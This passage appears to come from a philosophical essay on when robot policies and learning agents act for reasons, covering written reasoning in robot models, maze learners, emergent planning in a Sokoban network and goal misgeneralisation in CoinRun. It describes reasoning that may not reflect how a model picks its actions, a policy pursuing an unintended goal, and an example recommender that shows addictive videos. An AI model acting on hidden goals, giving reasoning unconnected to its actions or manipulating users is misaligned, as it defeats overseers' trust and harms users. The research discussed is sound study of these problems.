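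But the instruction must also affect the arm directly, not only through the stated reasoning, because success fell less when the reasoning was wrong than when the instruction was wrong. A person who had decided to lift the cream cheese wouldn't turn on the stove just because someone had mentioned the stove earlier. The substituted names were also fairly easy to ignore, because most of them belonged to objects that were not in the scene. If only one of the two texts describes something possible, a policy can succeed by following that one.

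In other policies, the written step has more or less influence on what the robot does. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paired the written reasoning of a policy called GraspVLA with an instruction for a different task. The policy carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction. They also describe an earlier policy whose success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when researchers used human feedback to rewrite its reasoning.

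*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a different test, which cuts the reasoning short. It measures the distance between the policy's output after all its reasoning and its output when it has to move after only some of the steps. This distance shows how much the remaining steps matter. It was notably small when the policy had written no reasoning at all, so the reasoning made little difference to how the policy moved. The researchers suspect this is because they built the policy from OpenVLA, which had learned to move without writing anything.

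Sometimes a robot states the right plan but its arm doesn't carry it out. *Do What You Say* (2025) treats this gap as the main obstacle for robots that reason in words. The gap need not mean that the words have no effect on what the robot does, since people also drop things they intend to hold. A result from self-driving cars is more worrying. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after further training that rewarded better driving. The predicted path often improved even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Reasoning can thus improve performance without reflecting how the model selects its output, and the same doubt arises for language models in general.

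Foutter and colleagues propose a strict standard, under which a car should turn right if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", whatever the camera shows. DeepThinkVLA doesn't meet this standard. We shouldn't expect a sensible robot to meet it in every case either, because a driver who has decided to turn right will still not turn into a wall. The standard rules out cases where the model has already selected a movement by some other route and the words have no effect on it.

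### Bratman's conditions

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention, unlike even a strong desire, settles what to do, constrains further planning, and persists until there is reason to reconsider. Someone who wants to visit London may still be weighing it against other trips. Once they intend to fly there on Friday, they have decided. They now have to work out how to get to the airport, and they can't also agree to host a dinner at home that evening. They keep to the plan unless something relevant changes, such as the airline canceling the flight.

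How far a written step *settles* what the robot does depends on what else can affect the movement. In RT-H and DeepThinkVLA, the original task also influences the movement directly, so the written step is closer to a strong desire that usually prevails. A subtask in π0.5 or an instruction from the Gemini planner comes closer to settling what the robot does, because it replaces the user's request as the instruction to the part of the system that moves the robot.

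The Gemini system also shows the second feature, at least in part. After the planner has chosen the rain jacket, the mover's steps are all means to packing it. Bratman also expects an intention to rule out conflicting plans. Some test tasks required a little of this, such as remembering how a desk was arranged and restoring it later. A harder test would be to give the robot a second request that conflicts with the first, such as lending the rain jacket to a guest, and check whether the planner detects the conflict.

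Persistence is the most difficult feature to establish. The robot with the water bottle seemed to keep the goal of picking up the bottle, and it changed hands when it had a reason to. A system with no memory that chose each step from scratch would behave the same way, because the bottle was still on the table and the request hadn't changed. DeepThinkVLA writes new reasoning after every ten outputs, so it may appear to persist only because similar inputs keep producing similar answers. The Gemini mover at least adds its written reasoning to the text it works from, so an earlier step can influence a later one.

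An experiment with two identical cups could separate these possibilities. Researchers would place the cups equally far from the gripper and ask the robot for one. After the robot writes "pick up the left cup" but before it moves, they would have it write its next step, with the first step either kept in memory or erased. If the robot sticks with the left cup only when the first step is in memory, that step is doing what Bratman says an intention does. The robot should also stick with the left cup if researchers move the right one slightly closer, but switch if they knock the left one over.

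Persistence also requires recognising when a goal has been achieved. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the July 2026 planner correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached in 57.4% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

### One agent or two

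When the mover carries out the planner's instruction to pick up the jacket, it is unclear who or what picks it up. If a foreman signals to a crane driver, who pulls levers to lift a girder, we say that the driver lifted the girder and the foreman had it lifted. We don't say that the driver merely had it lifted by the crane. So we need to know whether the mover is more like the driver or the crane.

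Like the driver, the mover understands instructions in ordinary language, divides them into smaller steps and can change hands when a bottle slips. But a driver also has reasons for doing what the foreman asks, such as earning a wage, and could refuse if the load looked unsafe. The mover's training explains why it complies but does not give it a reason of its own to comply.

Hansen and Xu also tested their planner with a person controlling the robot remotely in place of the mover. That person is certainly a second agent, who follows the planner's instructions for their own reasons. But the planner does the same job in both cases, so we can't tell how many agents there are by examining the planner alone.

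One argument for counting the planner and the mover as two agents, even when the mover is a model, comes from practical knowledge. People usually know without looking that they are reaching for something. The planner has a record of the instruction it sent, but it needs the video to find out what the arm did. However, Ian Waterman, a British man who lost all sense of where his limbs were through illness, learned to control his movements by watching them, and nobody concludes that his arms belong to another agent.

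Google DeepMind favours the other answer. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, compares the planner to "a high-level brain", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the two models as "one powerful and versatile system". These are engineering descriptions and prove little, but they fit the case well. If the mover has no goals except those the planner gives it, we can treat it as an unusually capable motor system that takes instructions in words and translates them into movement for the planner, which is the translation at issue in the interface problem. The arm's displacements are then related to packing the jacket as a typist's finger movements are to typing a word. To call the mover a separate agent, we would need to show that it has its own reasons for those displacements, and there is little sign of any.

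### Planners that write code

In several systems from late 2026, a language model can both call a movement model and send the arm direct commands. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) compares many versions of this design. The language model writes a program that might locate a red cube, move the gripper to its coordinates with a direct command, call the movement model to grasp it, and ask for help if the gripper is empty. *RoboArchitect* (2026) automates the design of such programs, including the choice of which parts of a task to leave to the movement model. It also describes Harness VLA, which uses the movement model only where the robot must make contact with an object.

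When these systems choose between a direct command and a movement model, they are choosing between means to an end, so Hornsby's teleological ordering applies to them. A command such as "move to this point" or a call such as "grasp the cube" is basic for them, because the program contains no instructions for how to do either.

The language model may finish its work before the robot starts. By default in *Toward Agentic Robotics*, the model writes the program while practising on training tasks and then reuses it for every test. In one mode, no language model runs during the test. The program is then much like the engineer's rule for raising a gripper whenever a sensor detects a cup, except that a model wrote it. It firmly settles what the robot will do and allows for reconsideration only in cases the model foresaw, such as an empty gripper. If anything had a reason for a particular grasp,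 it was the model that wrote the program, perhaps days earlier.

In *Embodied-Harness* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, controls the robot without a movement model. It looks at the scene, issues one of five types of command, such as moving, rotating or closing the gripper, and sees the result before choosing the next. After each attempt, a second copy of the model examines what went wrong and writes advice for the next attempt. Without any demonstrations, the system succeeded on 82.4% of attempts on a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which had trained on the full set of demonstrations, reached 46.0% and 20.7%.

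In this system, a standard calculation finds the joint angles. If *X* is the position and orientation the command specifies, and FK(*q*) is where the gripper ends up when the joints have angles *q*, the calculation looks for

*q** = the permitted *q* that minimises the difference between FK(*q*) and *X*

The language model specifies where the gripper should be, and a calculation that nobody would call a second agent supplies whatever joint angles will put it there. Davidson's "whatever it takes" descriptions therefore apply literally. If the model moves the gripper intentionally, it sets the joints intentionally only under a trivial description of that kind, such as "setting the joints to whatever angles will put the gripper there."

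## A game player that looks ahead: when a learned choice is made for a reason

A chess player may give up a queen because of what they expect to happen three moves later. Some programs choose moves similarly, by computing what each option would lead to, while others rely on a stored score for each move. The robot arm with the soup learned by copying people, but both kinds of program can learn from the results of their own play, which engineers call *reinforcement learning*. The learner makes a move, receives its next observation and a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in total.

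Dennett distinguished two kinds of animal that correspond to the two kinds of program, as Godfrey-Smith (2025) recounts in *Towers and Trees*. "Skinnerian" creatures learn by trial and error. "Popperian" creatures first test their options internally, so they can reject a bad one without carrying it out.

### Two learners in a maze

One example is a maze with two junctions and four exits. From the start, a left turn leads to junction A and a right turn to junction B. Junction A has exit 1, with a reward of 10, and exit 2, with a reward of 2. Junction B has exit 3, with a reward of 6, and exit 4, with a reward of 4. The first turn gives no reward, and a reward that comes one move later counts for 0.9 of its value.

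The first learner uses *Q-learning*, which stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after making move *a* in situation *s*. After each move it calculates an error:

δ = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the learner has just received, γ is the discount of 0.9, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the stored value of the best move in the new situation. The learner then adds αδ to *Q*(*s*, *a*), where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. As Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, this passes credit for a reward back to the earlier moves that led to it. In the maze, the learned value of taking exit 1 is 10, so the learned value of turning left at the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Turning right has the value 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the learner turns left.

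The second learner uses *forward search*. Butlin's example is the R-Max algorithm, which keeps one table of where each move leads and another of the reward to expect in each situation. To choose a move, it calculates the total reward from every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, then makes the first move of the best one. It also gets 9 for left and 5.4 for right.

Now someone empties exit 1. We put each learner at junction A, let it go through exit 1 once and find nothing, then return it to the start.

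| First move | Stored value before | Stored value after | Computed value before | Computed value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Right | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If α is 1, the first learner's value for exit 1 drops from 10 to 0. But it has not turned left at the start since the change, so its value for that turn is still 9 and it turns left again. When it reaches junction A, the best exit there is worth only 2, and the value of the left turn falls to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. It does not turn right until its next run. If α is 0.5, it turns left twice before it turns right. The second learner corrects one entry in its table of rewards, recalculates, and turns right immediately.

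Chess has far too many sequences of moves for a program to calculate them all. AlphaZero searches only the more promising ones and uses a learned estimate of how good the position at the end of each one is. Its designers gave it the rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, also combines search with learned estimates, but it learns its own model of what moves lead to.

### The same test on rats

Psychologists use a test like this, called *outcome devaluation*, on animals. In a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. Away from the lever, the experimenters then made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the two kinds. When the rats could press the lever again, no pellets came, so they could not learn by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats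 that had become averse to the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had become averse to the free ones.

Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing anyway. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual and the more flexible kind goal-directed. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) describes this difference in the same terms as the difference between the two learners. In goal-directed control, an animal or machine separately represents how good an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and combines the two. In habitual control, it has learned only how good the actions are.

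In the example of the burst pipe, pumping no longer fills the tank. With devaluation, the action still produces the result, but the result is no longer worth having. Someone who acts for the sake of a result should respond to both changes.

A system can change its behaviour immediately without searching at the moment of choice. The article *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* mentions Dyna, a method that treats planning as trying things out in one's head. Dyna uses a model of the environment to practise between real moves and update the stored values. If we gave the first learner such a model and time to practise, it too would turn right on its next run. The test shows that knowledge of consequences affected the move, but the learner may have used that knowledge earlier.

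Failing the test doesn't rule out intentional action either, since someone who opens the drawer where the forks used to be out of habit is still trying to get a fork.

### Dretske on learned behaviour

Butlin builds an account of agency on the work of the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. Dretske's account starts from simple learning. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system goes into a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and through learning that state comes to cause pecking. In Butlin's summary, an output of some type is an action, for Dretske, if it meets three conditions:

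1. Some type of internal state correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state correlates with that feature.

The third condition is meant to explain how a thought's content can affect behaviour. Once learning has given the bird's visual state the function of indicating red pellets, Dretske counts the state as a belief that a red pellet is there.

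Dretske also distinguishes *triggering* causes from *structuring* causes, which Ludwig (1993) illustrates with a thermostat in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. The triggering cause of the heating coming on is a drop in temperature. The structuring cause is the work of the person who wired the thermostat to turn on the heating, rather than the washing machine, when the temperature drops. For Dretske, reasons are structuring causes. The sight of this pellet triggers the peck, but the bird's reason for pecking lies in how its past experience connected the sight of red pellets with pecking.

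One of Ludwig's objections is that when we ask why someone did something, we don't seem to be asking about the distant past. If we became convinced that a person had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. Another is that a belief isn't tied to any particular behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may insult you back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. If a state becomes a belief by coming to cause a certain movement, it is hard to see how it could explain all these different responses.

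The second objection applies to the maze learner with stored values, because each stored value favours one particular move, but it has less force against the searching learner. The entry "a left turn leads to junction A" helped to send that learner left while exit 1 held a reward of 10, and right once exit 1 was empty. The entry affects behaviour only in combination with the values of the exits, much as a belief does with desires.

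### Butlin's minimal agents

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions count too many things as agents. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, has patterns of activation that correlate with pandas. Because of this correlation, it learned to output "panda" when such a pattern occurs. It therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

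Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks *sensitivity to instrumental value*. During its training, engineers showed it a picture, compared its answer with the correct one, and adjusted its parameters. Its answer did not affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to give one answer for the sake of what would follow. Both maze learners did learn to choose outputs this way, since a left turn earns no reward in itself and is worth making only because of where it leads. Butlin holds that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.

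This definition excludes some systems that look purposeful. A robot that follows an efficient route through a maze has learned nothing if a programmer wrote the route. The same is true of a program that only plans with a model its programmer supplied. A program that tries several slot machines to find the one that pays best does learn, but its choices don't change the situation it will face next.

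Butlin's most disputable exclusion is a system that learns to copy a reinforcement learner's outputs. It would make the same moves in the same situations, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because instrumental value played a role only in producing the examples it copied. The same reasoning excludes a robot arm's policy that learned to put soup in a basket purely by matching human demonstrations. However reliably it delivers the soup, it is not even a minimal agent by Butlin's criterion, because it was never sensitive during learning to what its own movements made possible.

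One reason to accept a condition about the past is that it explains whether behaviour is the system's own doing or its designers'. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent must control what it does and that it acquires this control by learning. In one of Räz's examples, a simple program has to block an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and learns from experience which way to go. As it learns, its designers decide less of what it does.

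Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance would not be an agent at first. Ludwig's example of a five-minute-old person suggests the opposite. Butlin argues in defence that an account based only on what happens at the moment of choice would have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, but they differ in why they came to produce it.

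### Facts that count in favour of a move

In a second paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that learners capable of forward search go beyond minimal agency and can act for reasons. Such a learner represents where each move leads and how good each outcome is, and it chooses its move on that basis. Given its goals, these facts count in favour of the move, and acting on such facts is close to what Hieronymi and Sandis mean by acting for a reason.

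The maze example supports this fairly well. The searching learner turns right because that leads to junction B, from which it can reach exit 3, which gives a reward of 6. If someone has secretly bricked up exit 3, the learner still turns right. The exit's reward can't explain that turn, since the exit no longer gives one, but the turn can be explained by the fact that the learner still *represents* exit 3 as giving 6. Erin left the room because of the same kind of mistake about the meeting. Davidson's account also fits, if the table of where moves lead can serve as belief and the table of rewards as a pro attitude.

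The tables also show under which descriptions the learner selected the move. Its first move might be at once a right turn, a step towards exit 3 and a step into the shade. The tables have entries for turns, junctions and exits but none for shade, so the shade played no part in the choice. The low-level output here is itself one of the options the search compares, unlike the gripper's half-centimetre displacements or a typist's finger movements.

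The learner with stored values does not act on a reason, although its number 9 represents the left turn as worth making. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, treat estimates of value as representing goals in terms of expected outcomes, but the number contains nothing about what makes the turn worth making. A person who can explain a left turn only by saying that left is the better way to go has likewise given a verdict without the reasons for it. The stored value comes from a history in which exit 1 gave a reward of 10, but nothing in the learner connects the left turn with exit 1 when it makes the choice.

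Rusanen and colleagues also raise a difficulty for search. They argue that a model of this kind represents the future states of the "synthetic" environment its designers specified, not objects in the real world. The difference hardly matters for a maze or a chessboard, because the game consists only of its squares and rules. It matters more for a robot reaching for a leaf. Even if the robot's model correctly predicts that one internal state will follow another, we would still have to show that those states correspond closely enough to the leaf, the hand and the distance between them.

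### Dung's reply

Dung thinks Butlin has described goal-directed control and called it acting for reasons. Goal-directed control can still be important, since rats that stop pressing the lever have it. But Dung points out that philosophers usually mean something more demanding by intentional action. In that tradition, reasons are, or depend on, mental states of the whole person.

Dung argues that without that restriction, too much would count as intentional. A person's motor system may also calculate the likely results of possible movements, using representations that the person can't reflect on or consciously experience. If calculating outcomes were enough, the resulting behaviour would be intentional action, whatever the person had in mind.

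A system can compare several options and select the best without acting for a reason. If a nervous climber's fear sets off a complete motor representation of letting go, the climber does not let go for a reason, even if the motor system compared several ways of opening the hand and selected the best.

But the climber's case depends on a conflict between one part of the person and the rest, since the motor system releases the rope although the climber never decided to. In the searching maze learner, no other part could have decided differently, because the search selects every move. So Dung's objection shows that search inside one part of a system is not enough to give the whole system a reason, but it leaves open whether search is enough when it controls everything the system does. Dung could answer that a system so simple has no point of view for the reasons to belong to, and that a calculation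 isn't the system's own just because it is the only one present.

### What it takes to have a reason of one's own

Dung proposes two conditions that are together sufficient for acting intentionally. The first is having beliefs. Dung takes the account of belief from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, and it doesn't require a system to resemble a human. On this account, the system's information must be separate enough from its motivation that the same information can serve different goals. The information must have some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties. The system must also group new information with what it already has about the same kind of thing, and revise its information in light of evidence.

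R-Max meets some of these requirements. Its table of where moves lead would work equally well with a different table of rewards, and it revises both tables as it learns. But it stores each situation as a separate row, so finding exit 1 empty would not change its entries for exit 2, even if both exits had identical green doors. Dung considers it conceivable that some current or near-future learners with models of their environment have beliefs in the full sense.

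The second condition is that one can reflect on one's reasons *as* reasons, and then endorse or revise them. Neither maze learner can do this. The searching learner compares exits, but it cannot consider whether the size of a reward is a good reason to go anywhere.

If this second condition were necessary, it would exclude young children and most animals. A two-year-old who drags a chair to the kitchen counter to reach a biscuit can't assess whether wanting a biscuit is a good reason for moving the chair. But the child wouldn't move the chair if the biscuit tin were empty or the biscuits were already on the floor, so it seems unreasonable to deny that the child moved it to get a biscuit. Anscombe also accepted that animals can act intentionally. Räz cites her remark about a cat, whose movements can be intentional although the cat has no explicit intentions or reasons.

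Dung leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way than by reflecting on them. Dung's examples of beings with at least a minimal degree of intentional agency are humans and "perhaps intelligent animals". The child with the chair is a good reason to think there is a simpler way. Reflection may still matter for other purposes, such as deciding whom to blame. Beliefs are more plausibly necessary than reflection, since having them explains why the child can use its knowledge of chairs for many different ends.

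### Degrees of agency or a yes or no

Dung thinks agency should be judged on five dimensions rather than by a single test: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (how far a system affects the world without human help), planning, and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The maze learner that searches has more agency than the one that uses stored values, because it has goal-directed control and scores at least as high on the other dimensions. But there may be no answer to whether a chess program has more agency than a rat. The program may plan further ahead, but it acts only in a game, while the rat acts in the physical world.

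Chai and Railton also treat each agent as a point in a space with several dimensions, and suggest that clusters of points might correspond to different types of agent. A sponge larva is near the bottom of their range. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to attach itself. Unlike Butlin, they see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind.

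*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes a single essential property of agency, the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one took a given action. On this proposal, the maze learner that searches is an agent and the one with stored values is not, although Butlin counts both as agents.

The graded accounts are better for comparing whole systems, and they don't require deciding exactly where agency begins. But a score for planning or autonomy doesn't establish why a system made a particular move, such as whether the learner turned right because exit 1 was empty. A system with a high score may still make a particular move out of habit, as the heavily trained rats did. Having beliefs requires information to be sufficiently separate from motivation, and because that separation is a matter of degree, it may be unclear in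 borderline cases whether a system has beliefs, and therefore whether it made a move for a reason.

### Planning in a network with no built-in search

R-Max searches because its designers wrote a search procedure. Many learned policies are networks without a hand-written search procedure, but we can't assume that such a network only stores values. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move, such as pushing one into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that learned Sokoban from 250 million moves, with no built-in model of the game, had learned to plan.

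They guessed that a plan would consist of two pieces of information about each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". The researchers recorded the network's activations during 3,000 puzzles and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on weighted sums of activations, to predict these directions. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Because the predicted moves had not happened yet, the activations carried information about the network's future moves and their effects on the boxes.

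The researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The routes became more accurate over those rounds, as one would expect if the network was still working on a plan.

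Since the network might carry this information without using it, Bush and colleagues altered the routes. A probe has a list of weights *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k*, such as "left" or "never". The researchers added this list to the activations *g* at the position of one square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

They did this in 200 puzzles designed with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 designed with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the network towards the start of the long one. The table compares the share of puzzles that the network then solved by the long route with the share it solved that way when the researchers instead added random numbers of similar overall size.

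| Altered route | Layer | Weights from probes | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random numbers varied widely between sets, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, especially for the box's route in the first layer. But the overall pattern is strong evidence that the routes help select the moves. It is better evidence than that from replaying recorded activations in the last layers of a robot's policy, because Bush and colleagues changed only a few squares and the network had to compute the remaining moves. In the examples they show, the probes also detected the long route in the network's activations after the change, so the network had formed a different plan.

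The network's ability to plan also emerged during training. The network began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute, and as it did, the probes got better at finding routes.

Engineers call this network "model-free" because it has no explicit model of its environment. Dung associates habitual control with model-free learning, and in the maze that was right. But the label describes how engineers built and trained a system. As the Sokoban network illustrates, it may not describe how the trained system selects its moves, so we have to look inside a learned policy to apply Butlin's argument to it. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban network represents where boxes will go and moves accordingly, which meets much of Butlin's condition. The evidence that it *evaluates* its plans is weaker than the evidence that it follows them, because the former consists mainly of examples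 in which a better route replaced a worse one.

A devaluation test would also be hard to run on the network. Bush and colleagues show it planning in puzzles where walls appear and disappear, which, like the burst pipe, changes what a move leads to. But the board doesn't show how much a filled target is worth. Researchers could remove a target, but they couldn't leave it in place and signal to the network that filling it no longer earns anything. Its information about routes may thus be tied to a single goal, unlike the child's knowledge of chairs. If it pushes a box left for a reason, that reason depends on a goal that training fixed in its parameters, and the routes alone don't establish which goal that is.

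## An agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin

Training can leave a network with a different goal from the one its trainers intended, and nobody will notice as long as both goals lead to the same moves. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time.

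### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on 100,000 such levels by reinforcement learning. They then moved the coin to random places the character could reach and let the policy play without further training. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and got the coin only when it happened to bump into it. Researchers now call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the policy's skills carry over to the new situation but it uses them for something other than what training rewarded.

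Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels cut these failures to about a third, and they became rarer as the share rose to 11%. A team at DeepMind repeated the experiment and posted recordings on a page called *coinrun videos*. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, their policy learned to go for it wherever it was.

A character that keeps running right will hit some coins by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested four policies on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved.

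| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three ways of moving right | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin always at the end | 59.13% |
| The same, then trained on the average of two possible rewards | 65.42% |
| The same, then trained on the reward a person picked | 71.70% |

The trained policy got the coin in well over half the levels, but it did only 3.63 percentage points better than random rightward movement. Its skill at avoiding obstacles could explain that gap, so its success rate doesn't show that it usually went for the coin. In one level it left the coin in plain view behind it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

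For the last two policies, Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that compared images from the training levels and the new levels, without receiving any reward in the new ones. It produced two possible rewards that both fitted the training levels, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The training levels gave no basis for choosing between them, so a person looked at an image of each and picked the coin.

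### Which description the button press falls under

Suppose the policy presses the right button halfway through a training level. At least four descriptions of this are true:

- It presses the right button.
- It moves the character right.
- It brings the character closer to the end wall.
- It brings the character closer to the coin.

The policy does each of the last three things by pressing the button. Operating the pump was a means of filling the tank, but getting closer to the wall is not a means of getting closer to the coin. The policy does both at once only because the coin is next to the wall. The man at the pump could also tell us what he was pumping for, whereas this policy can't answer the question "Why?".

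One way to answer for the policy is to ask what it would have done if running right and fetching the coin had required different actions, just as we could ask what Larry would have done if Gus had stopped offering haircuts or cream soda. Larry was going for the haircut even if Gus never stopped offering either. Likewise, the policy's parameters stopped changing when training ended, so from then on it would have run past a moved coin, whether or not anyone ever moved one.

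There is some evidence that such facts follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 policies to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most of them learned to reach one object and then had a second stage of training with another. The researchers then put each policy in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training had given the policies no practice in choosing between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. If each object *A* has a score *s*(*A*), and

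probability of choosing *A* over *B* = σ(*s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, then the scores correctly predicted which object a policy would favour in 89.7% of the pairs that had played no part in calculating them. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

Sometimes researchers can find the answer without a test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy whose rules a person can read. The policy had learned to reach a goal in one fixed layout, and its rules already showed that it hadn't learned the general task. When the researchers moved the goal or the surrounding lava, the policy got stuck. Getting stuck shows that the policy lacked the intended goal, but not that it had a different one. To distinguish these cases, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax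 Regret* (2025) also scores policies on the unintended goal, which is never used in training. A policy that does badly on the intended goal but well on the unintended one has kept its skills.

So the policy was not running right in order to get the coin, even before anyone moved the coin. It is harder to say what it was doing. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Reaching the end wall" was therefore also the wrong description, although it had fitted every earlier test.

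The same network has a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic helps train the policy but doesn't choose its moves. Its estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, and whether there was a coin made no clear difference. If we had looked inside the network and found only these estimates, we might have concluded that the policy was trying to reach the wall. As with the robots that write down their plans, we have to show that a state helps produce a movement before we can use it to explain what the movement is for.

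In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a policy's behaviour *consistent with* a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. Several goals can meet this condition at once, and the policy need not represent any of them. By this definition, the agent's behaviour during training was consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the end. Once the coin had moved, it was consistent only with reaching the end.

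People's goals can be unsettled in this way too. Someone who has met friends in the same pub every Friday for years may not know whether they go for the friends or the pub. If the friends start meeting elsewhere, the person may discover which it was, or may have to decide for the first time. If they have to decide, it would be a mistake to conclude that they had gone for that reason all along. The CoinRun policy can't make such a decision, but its behaviour might have been just as unsettled. If it had gone for the coin in some new levels and the wall in others, with no pattern, there would have been no fact about which of the two it was pursuing in training.

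### Ward and colleagues: what if the outcome were guaranteed?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition of the intention with which an agent acts. Its test makes the result certain whatever the agent does, whereas the burst pipe made the result impossible and devaluation made it worthless. If Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, she should lose interest in watering them once they are sure to grow anyway.

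In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by doing *a* if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So Bob intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

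The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂ that it could have followed. Let *U* be the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for it, and let *Y* be a set of outcomes. Leaving aside a refinement about random circumstances, the agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

E_π[*U*] ≤ E_π̂[*U*, with *Y* fixed as π would have left it]

and no smaller set of outcomes meets this condition. E_π[*U*] is the average utility of following π.

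Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches any video that matches that preference or is addictive. The algorithm's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It always shows addictive videos, so its expected utility is 1. If it always showed comedy, its expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Suppose addictive videos also have the side effect of keeping the user up late, which doesn't affect the algorithm's utility.

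| What we guarantee | Expected utility of always showing comedy | As good as addictive videos? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | No |
| The user stays up late | 0.5 | No |
| The user watches | 1 | Yes |
| The user watches and stays up late | 1 | Yes |

The algorithm intends the user to watch, and it doesn't intend the user to stay up late. The last row meets the inequality, but so does a smaller set containing only the user's watching. Without the rule about smaller sets, every side effect would count as intended when combined with something the agent wanted.

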